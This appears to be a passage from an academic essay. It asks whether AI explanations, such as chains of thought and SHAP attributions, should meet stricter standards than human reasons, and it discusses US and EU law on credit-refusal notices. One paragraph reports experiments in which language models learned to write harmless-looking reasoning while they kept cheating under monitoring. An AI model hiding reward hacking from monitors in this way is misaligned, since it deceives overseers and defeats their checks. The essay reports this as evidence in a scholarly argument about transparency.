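Language models are a partial exception, because a reason a model writes becomes an input to whatever it writes later in the same conversation. The model may therefore stay consistent with that reason for a while. But if the bank starts a new conversation for the next applicant, the earlier reason can no longer influence the decision.

### When people need to know about the design

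Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, cites Günther and Kasirzadeh as defenders of a double standard. They argue that some explanations have to describe a machine's design. Their example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed in 2018, killing 189 people. Its stability software relied on a single sensor for the plane's angle. When the sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down.

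Zerilli and colleagues want machines to be explained the way people explain their own actions, in terms of beliefs and desires. In this case, the explanation would be that the software "believed" the nose was too high and "wanted" to lower it. That is correct, and would even have let someone predict what the software did, but an engineer who wants to prevent another crash needs to know that the design depended on one sensor.

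Günther and Kasirzadeh add that engineers can usually examine and change a machine's design, but nobody can do the same with a loan officer's mind. This makes people more responsible for what machines do and gives them a default reason to demand more transparency. The argument works well for accident investigators and auditors, but it doesn't show that every loan applicant needs a description of the bank's software.

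Their other argument concerns models for which nobody can find suitable "beliefs". An image classifier may combine pixel values into an intermediate quantity such as

x₁⁷ × x₄ × ∛x₅ / x₂³

If a classifier's decision depends on a quantity that people have no word for, any belief they attribute to the classifier is a guess. An account of its design may then be the only accurate explanation available.

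This problem is serious for images but less so for loans, because the inputs to a loan model have names, such as income and late payments. The bank can truthfully tell an applicant that another £4,000 of income would have changed the result, even if nobody can name anything the model computed between the inputs and the result.

### Cross-examination, training and inspection

Barez and colleagues concede that they expect more from a chain of thought than people normally expect from each other. One of their reasons is that people's statements on important matters can be checked against evidence such as official documents, while researchers often rely on a model's reasoning without such a check. Peters mentions a related argument by Maclure that judicial norms and other institutional checks can make up for the limits of individual minds.

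This justifies more checking, but not necessarily a permanent double standard. If the bank starts checking the figures in its model's reasoning against the applicant's file, the difference largely disappears. A model is also easier to test than a person in one respect, because the bank can remove the postcode from a file and run the model again, but it can't make an officer forget the applicant and decide afresh.

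Barez and colleagues also argue that people don't normally go through training that separates what they think from what they say, whereas developers can train a model to hide an aim, deliberately or by accident. This seems the best reason for a stricter standard. In the experiments with monitored reasoning, language models learned to write harmless-looking text while they kept cheating. Zerilli had assumed that machine-learning systems were too simple to have deceptive motives, but he was discussing risk-scoring systems, for which the assumption was reasonable.

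People's stated reasons can be coached too, as when a lawyer advises a manager on what to put in a dismissal letter. But the manager usually still knows why she dismissed the employee, and a court can question her under oath. A model's developers may not know that training has shaped its explanations in a similar way, and asking the model may produce more of the same kind of explanation.

Their last reason is that law and morality protect people's private thoughts but don't stop researchers from inspecting a model's activations. This removes an objection to inspecting models, but it doesn't show that inspection will succeed. Attribution graphs gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts Anthropic's researchers tried. Since nobody can yet produce a complete internal account, requiring one would be unreasonable. It is much more reasonable to require a bank to rerun a file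 with one fact changed, which takes little effort and intrudes on nobody.

### A common standard that people may also fail

Vaassen arrives at a strict standard without treating machines differently from people. He calls a system transparent to someone to the extent that she can understand what causes its outcomes, including how changes in those causes would change the result. He argues that people need this knowledge to run their own lives.

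He imagines a system called GOV-1 that selects candidates for every government job, more reliably than any committee. Even if its decisions are accurate and fair, people who don't know its criteria can't prepare for it. They might spend years on a degree that makes no difference. If a rejected candidate learns that her references were the problem, she can predict that she will be rejected for similar jobs too, and she can look for better references.

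The same would be true if a committee of people made the decisions, so Vaassen needs no double standard. He also doesn't ask for an account of neurons or parameters, since someone can know that turning a switch makes the music louder without knowing how the switch works. Here he agrees with Zerilli and colleagues. But his standard excludes rationalisations, whether a person or a machine gives them. If a committee wrongly blames a candidate's references and she improves them, she is no better off than if she had been given no reason.

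### The grounds an official gave at the time

The equal-opacity argument also depends on society accepting the reasons people give. American courts reviewing government agencies accept the agencies' reasons only under certain conditions.

In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a court must judge an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave at the time. The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a company's managers benefit from shares they had bought while the company was reorganising, saying that earlier court decisions on managers' duties required this. The Court found that they did not. The commission also defended its order by appealing to its own experience of reorganisations, but the Court would not consider this because the commission had not relied on it when it made the order. The commission reconsidered the case, reached the same result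 on new grounds, and won when the managers returned to the Supreme Court in 1947.

The *Chenery* rule is mainly about timing, and does not guarantee that the stated grounds were the real cause of the decision. Courts normally avoid asking what an official was thinking, as the Supreme Court insisted in *United States v. Morgan* (1941). An official who hides a grudge behind a well-argued memo can satisfy the rule if she issues the memo with her decision. If courts applied the rule to a language model, they would accept a chain of thought written before the answer, but reject an identical text written only after the applicant complained.

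The rule still helps hold an agency to its stated reasons, as Peters argues conscience and social pressure do for people. The agency must defend the grounds it has put on record, and under *FCC v. Fox* (2009), it must acknowledge a change of policy and give good reasons for the new one.

Courts sometimes look beyond the official record to check whether a stated reason was the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, wanted the 2020 census to ask whether people were citizens. He said the Department of Justice needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Evidence showed that he had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for a department that would request it.

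The Supreme Court accepted that the evidence before Ross could have supported asking the question. But it found, by five to four, that the voting-rights reason was contrived, and sent the decision back to his department. The government then dropped the question. So the Court rejected a rationalisation even though a reasonable official might have reached the same decision honestly. It stressed that the case was unusual. Most officials never face such an inquiry into their motives, partly because courts respect the other branches of government and want officials to be able to deliberate frankly, and neither reason obviously applies to a bank's model.

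### What an American lender must tell a refused borrower

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, applies much the same standard to people and machines. Under its official interpretation, a lender's stated reasons must relate to the facts an officer actually reviewed or, if a scoring system made the decision, to the factors the system actually scored. A lender using a scoring system may not leave out a principal reason or say only that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

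The rules put faithfulness ahead of intelligibility. The lender must disclose a reason such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan, but it doesn't have to tell her how or why the car's age counted against her.

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB said that these duties apply however complex the lender's model is, so a lender can't use not understanding its own model as an excuse. It also warned that post-hoc methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. In a second circular, in 2023, the CFPB told lenders not to pick the closest item from a sample list of reasons if it wasn't the actual reason.

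A lender's duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, which the circulars only interpreted. The duty would remain even if both circulars were withdrawn. Such guidance can be withdrawn quickly, and the bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025.

### What European law requires of automated decisions

European data-protection law treats machines differently. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". This right doesn't cover decisions that people make entirely by themselves. But a lender can't always avoid the right by buying scores from another company. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly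 on it.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), its February 2025 ruling on the woman who couldn't get a €10 telephone contract, the Court explained what the right includes. The company that assessed her credit has to explain the procedure and principles it *actually applied* to her data to score her. So a general description of credit scoring would not be enough, and neither would a convincing account of her case that didn't match how her score was produced. The explanation also has to be concise and easy to understand.

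The company can't refuse simply by citing trade secrets. It has to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. This partly resolves the conflict between faithfulness and intelligibility, because experts can examine details that would be useless to her.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR right may miss. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems, including most systems for assessing people's credit, to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, even if an officer makes the final choice. If that person considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where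 other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

The date from which she can use it is unclear. The original Act made Article 86 apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) describes an amending law that then postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for one group, which includes credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for another. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from the main duties on such systems, so its original date may still stand. But it depends on the high-risk category, and a lender might argue that it has no effect until the rules defining that category apply.

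| Rule | Whose decisions it covers | Must the reasons be the actual ones? | Must they be intelligible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chenery* | US government agencies | They must be the grounds given at the time, and courts rarely look behind them | Clear enough for a court to review |
| Regulation B | Lenders, whether a person or a model decides | Yes | Specific, but the lender needn't explain why a factor counts |
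| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Organisations that make certain automated decisions | Yes | Yes, to the person affected |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Organisations that use certain high-risk systems, even if a person makes the final decision | It doesn't say so expressly | Yes, to the person affected |

Article 86 is the only one of these rules whose wording focuses on whether an explanation can be understood. Even so, a court could reasonably hold that an explanation is not "meaningful" if it misstates the system's role.

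### Can a feature attribution satisfy these rules?

The official interpretation of Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to pick the main reasons from a scoring system. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants or for those who scored at or just above the cutoff.

The applicant who scored 42 on the bank's scorecard had four years in her job, two late payments and no home of her own. Suppose applicants overall average six years in their jobs and one late payment, and half own homes, which gives an average score of 58. Suppose also that those who narrowly passed average three years and 0.6 late payments, and half own homes, which gives an average of 51.

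| Factor | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Years in job | −6 | +3 |
| Late payments | −5 | −7 |
| Home | −5 | −5 |

The numbers in the first column are the SHAP values from the earlier calculation. A notice based on them would give her short time in the job as the main reason, while a notice based on the second column would leave it out and start with her late payments. Both calculations are correct and the official interpretation allows both methods, so the law can require a lender to give the actual reasons without settling which reasons those are.

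With an opaque model, the bank also has to make sure that its explanation method doesn't include a factor the model never used. One version of SHAP can include such a factor when inputs are correlated, and a notice that listed it would break the rule.

A correct list of reasons may still be of little use to the applicant. Two banks that refused her over a late payment and a short job history could lawfully send her identical lists, because Regulation B doesn't require them to say whether either problem alone was enough to refuse her or only both together.

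That list would probably not satisfy *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which requires an explanation of how the company used her data. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result, as the Court suggested, would immediately distinguish the two banks. Under Article 86, a list of factors might cover the main elements of the decision, but the bank would still have to explain the system's role, such as whether an officer considered the score alongside other evidence or simply followed it.

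Before relying on an attribution under any of these rules, a bank should test it by changing the listed factors and running the file again. The bank has to change them together as well as one at a time, because a factor can matter even if removing it alone changes nothing.
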